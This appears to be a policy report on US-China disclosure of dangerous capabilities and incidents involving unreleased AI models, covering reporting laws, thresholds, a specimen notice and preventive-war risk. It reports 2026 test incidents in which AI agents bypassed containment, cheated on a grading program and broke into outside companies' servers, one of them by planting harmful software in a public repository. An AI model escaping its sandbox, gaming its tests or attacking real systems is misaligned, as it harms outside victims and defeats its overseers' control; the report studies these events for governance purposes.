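The deadlines for a "critical safety incident" are shorter. A developer has 15 days after discovering one to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's parameters, tampering with them, or loss of control over a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if it does this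 outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An OpenAI model's entry into an Australian government statistics service in June would probably not have met this definition on the public facts, although it is a natural case for an international incident channel.

New York has passed a similar law, which will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours once it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress could disrupt both laws. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily override certain state AI laws. If a federal law replaced SB 53 without a similar rule on internal use, the United States would lose its most direct legal source of information about unreleased models.

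### What employees and intelligence agencies can add

Employees may know about a dangerous result that their managers have decided not to report. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a reasonable belief that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give the person who raised a concern monthly updates on their response. The protection leaves out many people who might notice a problem, such as an engineer who uses an unreleased model every day but has no safety role.

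The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's AI Office accepts anonymous reports. China's rules on generative AI give users of a service the right to complain to the authorities, but this does little for an employee who knows about a model with no outside users.

Officials can also learn from insiders' accounts in the press, such as those Mills gathered in November. But a government would be rash to base a message to a rival on anonymous claims when it could ask the company for the test results.

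American intelligence agencies face restrictions on collecting information about US companies, so they are better placed to study Chinese laboratories than American ones. They can still cooperate with companies openly, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the NSA and other agencies to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. China's armed forces have used local "rapid response groups" since 2018 to monitor commercial breakthroughs and put companies in touch with military users. Asia Society's briefing describes these groups as a direct way to pass military assessments upward. Information gathered this way is hard to use in a disclosure, since sharing it could reveal how the state obtained it.

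### China's review before public release

The CAC requires companies to register generative AI services and, for foundational language models, to carry out security assessments. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. A model used only internally therefore falls outside the main Chinese review, however capable it is.

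Testing capacity is also scattered. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions present as their counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, does not test models, though several of its members do. According to Asia Society, Chinese testers do not appear to have worked as closely with companies as CAISI has. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, issued in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, lists cyber, biological and nuclear misuse and loss of control among its risks. It provides terms for reporting these risks but does not require reports.

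China has done more to prepare for emergencies. Elmgren and Koh note that its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents with earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The plan directs officials to prepare for such events but does not set up a system for companies to report what their models can do. Under separate CAC rules, in force since November 2025, most network operators must report a serious cybersecurity incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. An internal model that broke into another company's network could trigger those rules. Elmgren and Koh consider incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries, but argue that the governments should build a channel without waiting for it to mature.

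Beijing may still be well informed despite these gaps in the published rules. The National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to assist intelligence work, and party and security bodies can question companies without relying on AI regulation. A foreign government can read the CAC's rules but has little way of knowing how often this happens.

### Europe's compute threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if it is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the EU threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan how much computing power they will use well before training, so this notice can arrive before training ends.

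It is less clear whether the duty covers a model that a company keeps to itself. Most duties in the Act apply only once a provider places a model on the EU market, and the Act generally exempts research and development before that point. Its preamble suggests that a model used only for internal processes does not count as being on the market if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An American company could therefore argue that it need not notify Brussels of an internal research model. The Commission negotiated with Anthropic for access to Mythos and confirmed an agreement on 1 June, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

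Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show compliance, sets deadlines for an initial report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day deadline covers the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying itself out of the company. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

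### The power to share information abroad

Once a government has the information, it may not be free to pass it on. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' confidential business information without legal authorisation. Executive Order 14409 adds nondisclosure terms for model access, and results from its classified benchmark would need clearance before officials could show them to another state. An incident notification could often avoid these obstacles by describing only what had happened, but a capability disclosure is likely to include the details that the rules protect.

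The US government has also discouraged companies from sharing models directly with an ally. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from the two companies. The administration had asked developers not to share models with the institute before release, but it had dropped the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Since sharing models with Britain was contentious, sharing them with China will need an explicit decision from the top of the administration.

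Europe has the clearest legal route for sharing such information abroad. The AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in countries with which they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement. China requires official approval before anyone gives a state secret to a foreign party, and its authorities have wide discretion over what counts as a state secret.

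| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Do internal models count? | Can the information go to a foreign government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US federal government** | An incident, under the October demand. Access before release is voluntary. | "Immediately" for incidents; access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Yes for incidents. For capabilities, only if the company volunteers. | Only with legal authority, and with clearance if the information is classified |
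| **California** | A company's assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, or a critical safety incident | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule; 15 days for incidents, 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Yes | SB 53 provides for sharing with federal and state bodies and does not mention foreign ones |
| **China** | A planned public service, or a serious cybersecurity incident | Before launch; one to four hours for most cybersecurity incidents | Not for the review before launch. A cybersecurity incident may involve one. | State secrets need official approval |
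| **European Union** | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations, or a serious incident | Two weeks; two to fifteen days for incidents under the code | Unclear if the company never places the model on the market | Yes, to regulators covered by a confidentiality arrangement |

### Following one finding to the contact point

Suppose that in February 2027 testers at an American company discover that an unreleased model can disable the control software of a regional power grid without human help. The model has not attacked anything, and the company plans to use it only for its own research. The finding would have to pass through five stages to reach the Chinese government.

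1. **From the testers to the company's leaders.** Managers may doubt that a result from a simulated grid would hold for a real one, and order more tests. The monitoring team required by the accord gives the testers somewhere to take their concern.

2. **From the company to a government.** This is where the finding is most likely to stall. There has been no incident, so the October demand does not apply, and without a planned release the 30-day window never opens. The company might tell CAISI voluntarily. If it writes an assessment of the risk from internal use, California should receive a summary, perhaps three months later.

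3. **From California to Washington.** SB 53 lets state officials pass incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and national security. It is less clear that this permission extends to the summaries on internal use, so the finding might sit in a state emergency office.

4. **From the first federal office to an agreed assessment.** CAISI would need access and staff to repeat the test, and the NSA might compare the result with its classified benchmark. The NSA carries out cyberattacks as well as defending against them, so it may prefer to keep the capability secret.

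5. **From the assessment to the contact point.** Officials must decide that telling China is worthwhile, settle the company's objections and remove classified details. They then need someone to send the message, and neither government has named the agency that will staff the channel.

If the model had disabled a real grid, the second stage would probably take hours or days, because the October demand would apply and California's 24-hour rule might also apply.

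A Chinese company that made the same finding would not have to submit the model for the CAC's review, since the company offers no public service. If the CAC learned of the danger anyway, its warning could quickly reach Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who sits on the party commission above the agency. But the Foreign and Commerce Ministries, which deal with Washington, do not control the security and military bodies that might hold the information, so China's leaders could know about the model without telling the country's negotiators.

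## Choosing what to report

When the officials who deal with the other country learn of a finding about an unreleased model, they have to decide whether to pass it on and how much to say. They might report only incidents. They might also disclose the results of dangerous-capability tests, give notice of large training runs and releases, or regularly declare every system that could do serious harm. These four levels of disclosure run roughly from least to most sensitive. The planned US-China channel covers only incidents. Under the most precise definition of an incident available, the AI accidents that companies disclosed that summer would probably have required just one message about an unreleased model.

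### Four levels of disclosure

**Incidents.** There is no official definition of an incident. Elmgren and Koh, of the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), define it as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly, or someone compromises or misuses it. The event must also endanger people or property badly enough to need "an urgent large-scale response". Slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance, do not count. They would also leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other mechanisms.

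The definition is narrow because it requires a large-scale response. If a model broke into one company's network and engineers shut it out the same afternoon, the event would not qualify. An incident notification lets the other side know what happened and, if the sender is honest, that nobody intended it. Such notifications do not cover dangerous models that have not yet caused trouble, like the one in the power-grid example, and may not cover near misses like the one with the cargo ship.

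A leading Chinese proposal, Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), is wider. It calls for the two governments to communicate about major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, significant AI-enabled cyber events, large failures that affect critical infrastructure, and AI vulnerabilities. This list extends into capability disclosure, because a model can behave unexpectedly in a laboratory without endangering anyone, and a vulnerability is not an event. If Chinese negotiators took Xiao's view and American ones took Elmgren and Koh's, they could agree on an "incident channel" but expect quite different messages from it.

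Careful wording alone will not be enough, so the two governments could test their draft criteria on past incidents before they settle a text. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need escalation and tried them on ten cases, ranging from cyberattack to psychological harm. They found that such criteria depend on the underlying definitions and that some common design choices lead people to systematically miss serious cases.

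Sharing the results of dangerous-capability tests would be a capability disclosure. Barnett proposes that the United States and China share the locations of major AI data centres and "updates on internal AI capabilities", which would include the capabilities of unreleased models. Barnett expects such sharing to lay the diplomatic groundwork for later verification and to help each state judge whether its rival is close to building a catastrophically dangerous system. The proposal is only a few sentences long and does not specify which capabilities to report, how often or in how much detail.

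Even a full set of test results would leave out how the model works, how many copies are running, whether the state plans to use it, and anything the testers did not think to look for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already separates capabilities from incidents in NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). An incident report there is a formal notification to a designated authority, whereas companies share information about worrying capabilities in a continuing exchange.

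Bessent expects talks on testing methods, which would not go this far. A Brookings commentary recommends that technical experts from the two governments meet often to share plans and research on assessing model risks, without bargaining over concessions.

**Notice of large training runs or releases.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a stage of cooperation in which the United States and China notify each other before training runs and deployments that exceed agreed thresholds. From a training notice, the other country learns that a more capable model may be coming, but not what it will be able to do.

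The order of sensitivity is not strict, because a notice that gives only a start date reveals less than a detailed test report. Companies find pre-notification harder to accept mainly because it covers every run above the threshold, dangerous or not, and so exposes their plans. Notice of a release is easier to give because the public will soon hear the same news, but it adds little for the same reason, and it never covers models that stay inside the company.

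**Regular declarations.** In the same stage, Scher and colleagues would have the two countries make annual confidential disclosures about "high-consequence AI systems". Each would cover the system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware it runs on, and the locations and capacities of data centres. They would exclude model weights (the numerical parameters needed to run the model) and algorithms, which could help a rival build its own system.

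This is the second of six stages, and a ban on large training runs takes effect in the fourth. Scher and colleagues call the sequence a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it as a plan. A government that only wanted to reduce misunderstandings could stop at the second stage. However, the text does not define "high-consequence" or set the thresholds for advance notice, and two governments would probably spend most of their time on those points. Barnett is also one of the four main contributors to this proposal, so its overlap with *The Closing Window* does not show independent agreement.

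A full declaration gives the other side the most complete picture and makes it a breach to omit a system, which would otherwise be allowed. Its weakness is that it can come too late. Mythos went from internal use to a public announcement in six weeks, so an annual declaration could have missed the whole time it was secret. When US officials were considering quarterly reports from domestic developers, IAPS recommended extra reports between the regular dates because a quarterly schedule might miss rapid breakthroughs.

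### Why thresholds are hard to set

Governments have found it easier to decide what to report about missile tests. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each notice includes the planned date, launch area and impact area. China is not a party to the agreement, but it gave the United States some warning before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

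States can easily agree on whether a missile launch has taken place, because it happens at one moment and satellites detect the heat of the engines. The receiving state can then compare what it sees with the notice. Three facts in the notice are enough to prevent a false alarm, and none of them reveals how the missile works.

AI development has no single event comparable to a launch, because a developer may train one large model and then adjust it into several versions over many months, and a dangerous capability can appear at any point. The data centre looks much the same from outside throughout this process. Barnett adds that nobody knows in advance which capabilities a model will have, so governments may not learn where a dangerous threshold lay until a developer has crossed it.

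Training compute is the easiest threshold to write down, and companies can estimate it before training starts. The final agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They concede that nobody knows how much training produces a particularly dangerous model, so they chose low limits. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, already exceed the upper limit.

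Better training methods make any fixed compute threshold out of date. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous capability requires 10²⁶ operations today, the threshold in California's law. After two years, developers could reach it with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations at the slower rate, or 2.8 × 10²² at the faster one. A treaty that kept the original threshold would not cover the model in either case, and negotiators can hardly schedule reductions when the estimates differ so widely.

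Training compute is also a poor guide to how two models of similar size differ. The internal model behind OpenAI's accident in July 2026 was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's public models, but it caused most of the damage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that used exceptionally high reasoning effort on their tasks were mainly responsible. That effort comes after training, so it does not count toward a limit on training compute.

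Test scores are closer to what the other state wants to know, but they depend on how the tests are run. Scher and colleagues point out that a newly discovered way of prompting an old model could make it do much better on a critical test. The model would then cross the threshold without being retrained. Results also vary with the tools a model has, the time it gets and whether its safeguards are on. Barnett warns that benchmarks often fail to capture important capabilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk.

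OpenAI's accident happened during a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the accident. Most of the agents involved had already worked out the answers they needed by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grading program would require more. They then broke into another company's systems, which did not improve their scores. A government monitoring only the scores would have missed the break-in, which was the most alarming thing the model did.

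The two governments could avoid these problems by using compute to decide which models developers must test, and test results to decide which ones a state must report. They could also require notice when a developer makes a particular decision, such as limiting a model to selected partners for security reasons. Under such a rule, Washington would have had to tell Beijing about Mythos by 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced its limited release. But the rule would not have required notice before the public learned of Mythos, and it would not cover models that a company never meant to release. To cover those, the trigger would have to be an internal decision, such as the special review that Anthropic held before staff could use Mythos widely.

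Barnett advises acting early because clear warnings may come too late, which for notices means setting low thresholds. These burden companies less than low limits on training, because a company that reports a harmless model can keep using it. But officials who receive dozens of routine notices may not give an important one enough attention.

### The test incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from four American companies broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic, Google and Meta had all used tests from the same contractor, Irregular, in which an error left the models connected to the internet. In the Claude and Gemini tests, the model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's computers, but it reached real computers instead.

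Anthropic found its cases by looking for them after OpenAI disclosed its own accident on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and within a day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the incidents. In one incident, Mythos 5 placed harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour. Another involved an internal research model that Anthropic did not plan to release. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

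Google's delay was about as long. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular told the AI companies about the problem in late July, and Google publicly confirmed the incidents on 18 September. Meta disclosed on 6 August that one of its models had exploited a security flaw in an outside service, according to *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (ABC News, 2026).

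The OpenAI case was more serious. Agents running an internal-only research model bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet, and from 11 July they broke into the American company Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know which model was responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and publicly disclosed the incident the next day.

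Of these events, only this one would probably have called for a message to Beijing under Elmgren and Koh's definition. OpenAI stopped the tests, quarantined the model's weights and delayed its most advanced training runs. Even then, an American official could have argued that two companies had dealt with the problem themselves and that no large-scale response was necessary. Because the channel is voluntary, nobody could have overruled that official.

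The earliest honest message would have gone out on 20 July, nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face and one day before OpenAI told everyone. It would have given Beijing little new information, though an official statement that this was an accident might have been more convincing than a company's. The timing would have mattered much more if the victim had been Chinese. From 16 to 20 July, a Chinese company in Hugging Face's position would have known that an advanced AI agent was attacking it, but would have been unable to tell whether another state was behind the attack.

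| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | Incident notification under Elmgren and Koh's definition? | Capability disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model | From April | 24 July | Unlikely | Not because of these incidents, though Mythos 5's known cyber abilities would have called for one anyway |
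| Gemini | May | Late July | Unlikely | Unlikely, since the model used basic methods |
| Meta's model | Date not public | By 6 August | Unlikely on the public facts | Unclear |
| OpenAI's internal model | July | 20 July | Probably, on 20 July | Yes, possibly in late June |

A rule on capability disclosure would have separated these cases differently. Claude and Gemini got in with basic methods, so their incidents revealed poor containment more than new abilities. OpenAI's internal model found and combined previously unknown flaws, an ability that a rival would want to hear about. Signs of it appeared well before the July break-in. An internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. If they had recognised what they were seeing and told the government, Washington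 could have sent a capability disclosure about two weeks before the break-in. Under any rule, though, a state will probably learn of a capability no sooner than the company's managers do.

Pre-notification might have produced the earliest message. OpenAI began training several new research models in May and June, none of them for public release. If those runs had exceeded the threshold, Beijing would have received notice in the spring that a large run was about to start, but no information about what would follow. An annual declaration would have listed the model only if the reporting date fell between its training and its quarantine, or if the rules also covered systems no longer in use.

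It is less obvious whom a state should notify. Elmgren and Koh include unintended cross-border effects in the scope of their channel, but their definition requires a large-scale response. Suppose that one of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's software belonged to a Chinese company. This is possible, because programmers everywhere use the repository and Anthropic's account does not give the systems' locations. The stated scope would be a reason to tell Beijing, but the incident would not meet the definition. A lower threshold for events that reach the other country would remove this conflict. It would also better match Beijing's likely concerns, because a government cares more about an intrusion into its own networks than about a larger one elsewhere.

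Xiao also reports that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain OpenAI's agent. This did not entitle Beijing to be notified, and because anyone can run an open-weight model, Z.ai and the Chinese government may not have known about it at the time. But the case undercuts the assumption that one country causes an AI incident and the other is only affected by it.

It is also unclear how a bilateral channel should handle an accident in a third country. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute announced that Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during its tests. The institute contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. A rule based on the developer's nationality would make the United States responsible for telling China, while a rule based on who ran the test would make Britain responsible,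 even though it is not part of the channel.

The Claude incidents also show why an early notice should separate facts from explanations. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and accepted that the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims in July. If Washington had passed the first explanation to Beijing as settled, Beijing might have taken the correction as proof of a lie. Elmgren and Koh's plan to limit the channel to factual, technical information would reduce this risk, especially if the sender said plainly in the first message that the cause was still unknown.

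### A specimen capability notice

No government has published a template for a capability disclosure. Elmgren and Koh suggest starting from existing formats for incident reports, such as the OECD's common reporting framework, but those formats describe harm that has occurred or might have occurred. The notice below is for the invented model in the power-grid example. It assumes that Washington has decided to tell Beijing and that both sides have agreed on which fields the notice should contain.

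| Field | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Type of notice | Capability disclosure. No incident has occurred. | An official in a hurry could otherwise take the message for a warning of an attack. |
| Reference and date | 2027-03, 12 April 2027 | Both sides can discuss the model later without naming it. |
| Developer | **Withheld**, except that it is a company under US jurisdiction | Beijing needs to know which government is responsible. The company's name would tell spies and thieves where to look. |
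| Status | In internal use since January 2027, with no outside users and no planned release | This helps Beijing judge how soon other people might get hold of the capability. |
| Capability | In a simulation, the model disabled the control software of a regional power grid without human help. | This is the purpose of the notice. One plain sentence is harder to misread than a score. |
| Test conditions | Safeguards off, up to 30 hours per attempt, success in at least one attempt in ten. Testers checked the successes for cheating. | The result means little without them. Claude worked for between 10 and 34 hours in the runs that led to Anthropic's incidents, so a one-hour test could miss the capability. |
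| Confidence | CAISI has repeated the developer's result. Moderate confidence that it would hold for a real grid. | Without this, Beijing might dismiss a company's claim or overreact to a simulation. |
| Method and flaws used | **Withheld** | A description could help the recipient, or anyone who stole the notice, to attack a grid. |
| Systems at risk | Control software of a type common in many countries. Operators should remove unnecessary internet connections. | Beijing can act on the warning without learning the method. |
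| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ operations | A broad band is enough to show that the model is large. An exact figure could reveal how efficiently the company trains its models. |
| Weights and algorithms | **Withheld** | Scher and colleagues exclude both even from their annual declarations. |
| Data centre | **Withheld** | Scher and colleagues and Barnett would share locations in a wider exchange. Here the location would not help Beijing protect its grid, and it could help a saboteur. |
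| Protection of the model | A small number of staff have access, and the company monitors all use. | Beijing also has reason to fear theft by a third party. Further detail would help the thief. |
| Use by the US government | **Withheld** | Washington is unlikely to rule out military or intelligence use, and a false denial would discredit later notices. |
| Next update | By 12 July 2027, or within seven days if access widens or an incident occurs | The capability may grow as people find better ways to prompt the model. |

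Beijing could act on this notice the day it arrived, because grid operators can check their internet connections without knowing which flaws the model used. It would also learn that an American company had a potential weapon. Whether the notice is worth sending despite that disclosure depends on how Beijing would use the knowledge. Beijing would also need a way to check the claims before relying on them.

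The entry on flaws is the hardest to justify to China. If Chinese grids run the same software, they remain exposed to a weakness that American testers understand in detail. In the software industry, whoever finds a flaw customarily tells the manufacturer in private so that it can fix the product for all its customers. A line confirming that the manufacturer had the details would make the notice more reassuring, with little downside. But Washington could add it only if the NSA had not decided to keep the flaws for its own use.

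Beijing would probably read the blank entry on government use as a yes. The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing to leave that field blank in every notice, whatever the truth. Neither government could then infer anything about a particular model from a blank, and neither would have to choose between a damaging admission and a lie.

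## What a state risks by telling a rival

An American official could reasonably object to sending Beijing the notice about the grid model. Chinese researchers might copy the capability, spies might try to steal the model, and hackers might find the flaws the model exploits before anyone fixes them. If the notice revealed a large enough American lead, China might even sabotage or attack the project, though this looks unlikely on present evidence. Careful drafting can greatly reduce the risk of copying, theft and hacking, but it does little to reassure a government that fears for its survival. News of AI that automates AI research would be more dangerous to share than news about a power grid, while incident notifications are usually safer.

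### Copying, theft and unfixed flaws

Researchers work on a problem with more confidence once they know that someone has solved it. The notice doesn't explain how the model was built, but Chinese laboratories would still learn that current techniques can produce such a model. They might then fund work they would otherwise have considered too risky.

Companies often disclose this kind of information themselves. Anthropic announced what Mythos could do six weeks after internal use began, and the public learned before an AI model's release that it had proved the Riemann hypothesis. If Washington had told Beijing about Mythos at the start, Anthropic would have lost a few weeks of its lead. This argument is weaker for abilities that no company would advertise, such as disabling power grids, and for models that their developers never intend to release.

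Theft is a more serious concern because a thief gets the model itself. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The notice withholds the developer's name and the data centre's location, but this gives limited protection because only a few American companies could have trained the model. However, Chinese intelligence services already have strong reason to target all of those companies, so they would mainly learn from the notice that now is a good time to try. Washington could therefore have the company tighten its security before the notice goes out.

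A disclosure may also draw attention to unpatched flaws. If Washington had told Beijing in March 2026 that an American model could find flaws in every major operating system, Chinese hackers could have searched the same systems while American companies were still writing patches. The usual remedy is to delay disclosure until the flaws are patched.

Incident notifications raise a similar problem, since a full account of how an AI agent escaped would show attackers a hole in the company's defences. But the sender can immediately report the escape and the systems affected, then explain the method after the company has closed the hole.

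### What a rival assumes when it hears nothing

Telling a rival nothing is also dangerous. AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that rivals will therefore probably disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, and that two states might go to war, each expecting to win. Secret cyberattacks make this worse, because a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent has already broken into its systems.

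Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about how much this uncertainty matters. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's abilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer because states would form similar expectations. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. A government could accept both arguments and still favour disclosure, because it can report what one model does without developing the next one faster.

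By late November 2026, Beijing could learn from the press that the leading American companies were holding back much stronger models, but not how much stronger they were. A cautious Chinese planner would have to prepare for a large gap, even if the actual gap was small.

Disclosure can also raise the risk of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* acknowledges that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it. A detailed disclosure might turn complacency in Beijing into alarm.

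### The preventive-war argument

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain how such alarm could lead to war. The United States might develop AI that outperforms people at most or all mental tasks well before anyone else does. This might give it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way in every area of power indefinitely. A rival government could fear that the United States would use the advantage to end its country's independence, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". Because the rival would be in a stronger position to fight before the advantage arrived than afterwards, it might strike early and accept a risk of nuclear war. This could happen even if the advantage is technically impossible, as long as the rival believes in it.

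Patell and Guest also explain why a rival might hold back. It may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that Washington would use it for trampling. It may also expect to catch up. Disclosing an extremely powerful American model could weaken the first two doubts by giving Beijing evidence that the advantage was possible and near. It would give Beijing no new reason for trust, because it would not show how Washington would behave.

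Patell and Guest consider a related problem with their own proposals. If the Pentagon tried to reassure rivals by allowing more oversight of secret weapons developed with AI, they might take the change as a sign that such weapons were coming. Patell and Guest think the gains would probably outweigh this risk, because a change in procedure is only weak evidence of an overwhelming weapon. A notice of a model's test results would be much stronger evidence, so their argument does not fully apply to capability disclosures.

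The argument has some historical support. States have fought preventive wars against rivals that seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, and the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Beijing may also see little difference between an American company and the American state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers discussed AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system that surpassed people at the game of Go. Those military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to US state power. If their view is typical, telling Beijing in the notice that a private developer owned the model would do little to reassure it.

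Some proposals would make force against AI projects lawful. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues permits "Protective Actions", including limited military action as a last resort, against a state that is developing superintelligence. Other members could not obstruct reasonable Protective Actions, but they would review them for abuse. Under such a treaty, a government that reported its own forbidden project would give its rivals legal grounds for an attack, so violators would have a strong reason to stay silent.

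The best evidence against the argument is that both countries have nuclear weapons. Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even AGI would let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival in a single strike, because the defender could use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably, and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. If China's leaders share this view, they can fall far behind in AI without risking invasion. Mueller replies in the same collection that beliefs matter more than technical facts, because leaders might attack out of fear of a disarming strike that could never work.

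In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash identified conditions that push states towards preventive war and applied them to AGI. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analysed three scenarios and found that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but that states were relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If the United States had such a monopoly, China revealing that it had almost caught up might therefore be more dangerous than the United States revealing its lead.

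These conclusions are theoretical because no state has yet faced a rival with AGI. The closest thing to a real test is Mythos, an American company's model with exceptional hacking abilities. Beijing learned of it in April 2026 and agreed to talks in May. Mythos was far from a decisive advantage, so the case suggests only that a striking capability does not by itself provoke an attack.

What a state discloses can make an attack more or less tempting. According to the later version of Burdette and Demelash's study, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, this depends on the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, its costs, and whether leaders consider conflict inevitable. Revealing a data centre's location would make an attack easier, whereas regular talks might make conflict seem less inevitable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*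 (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient so that an attack on it would achieve less. A country that had done this could disclose more with less fear of sabotage.

News of automated AI research is the hardest to share safely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* considers a preventive attack especially likely if one side could clearly see that its rival's AI was undergoing an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors. A frank disclosure might reveal this. Washington might then be unable to calm Beijing by deleting the model, because, as Barnett points out, a state may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy. It would need to offer something else, such as a costly signal, an action so burdensome that an insincere state would not take it.

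### A rule for deciding

Officials can set the benefits of disclosure against its costs with a simple rule. They should disclose if

**(p₀ − p₁) × L > c**

where p₀ is the chance of a harmful misjudgement if they stay silent, p₁ is the chance if they disclose, L is the loss from a misjudgement, and c is the cost of the information that leaks. L and c must use the same unit, such as billions of dollars.

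Suppose, using invented numbers, that p₀ is 2%, p₁ is 1.5%, L is 1,000 and c is 4. Disclosure lowers the chance of a misjudgement by half a percentage point, a benefit of 0.005 × 1,000 = 5. Since 5 is slightly more than 4, the government should disclose. If disclosure lowered the chance only to 1.7%, the benefit would be 3 and the government should stay silent.

This version leaves out the chance that the rival understands the notice correctly and attacks because of it. If *a* is the extra chance of such an attack, and the attack would do as much damage as a misjudgement, the condition becomes (p₀ − p₁ − a) × L > c. In the example, an extra chance of 0.1% cancels the whole advantage of disclosing. If the extra chance is 1%, disclosure does more harm than good even when the leaked information is worthless.

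| Invented case, with L = 1,000 | p₀ | p₁ | a | c | Benefit | Disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability disclosure | 2% | 1.5% | 0 | 4 | 5 | Yes, narrowly |
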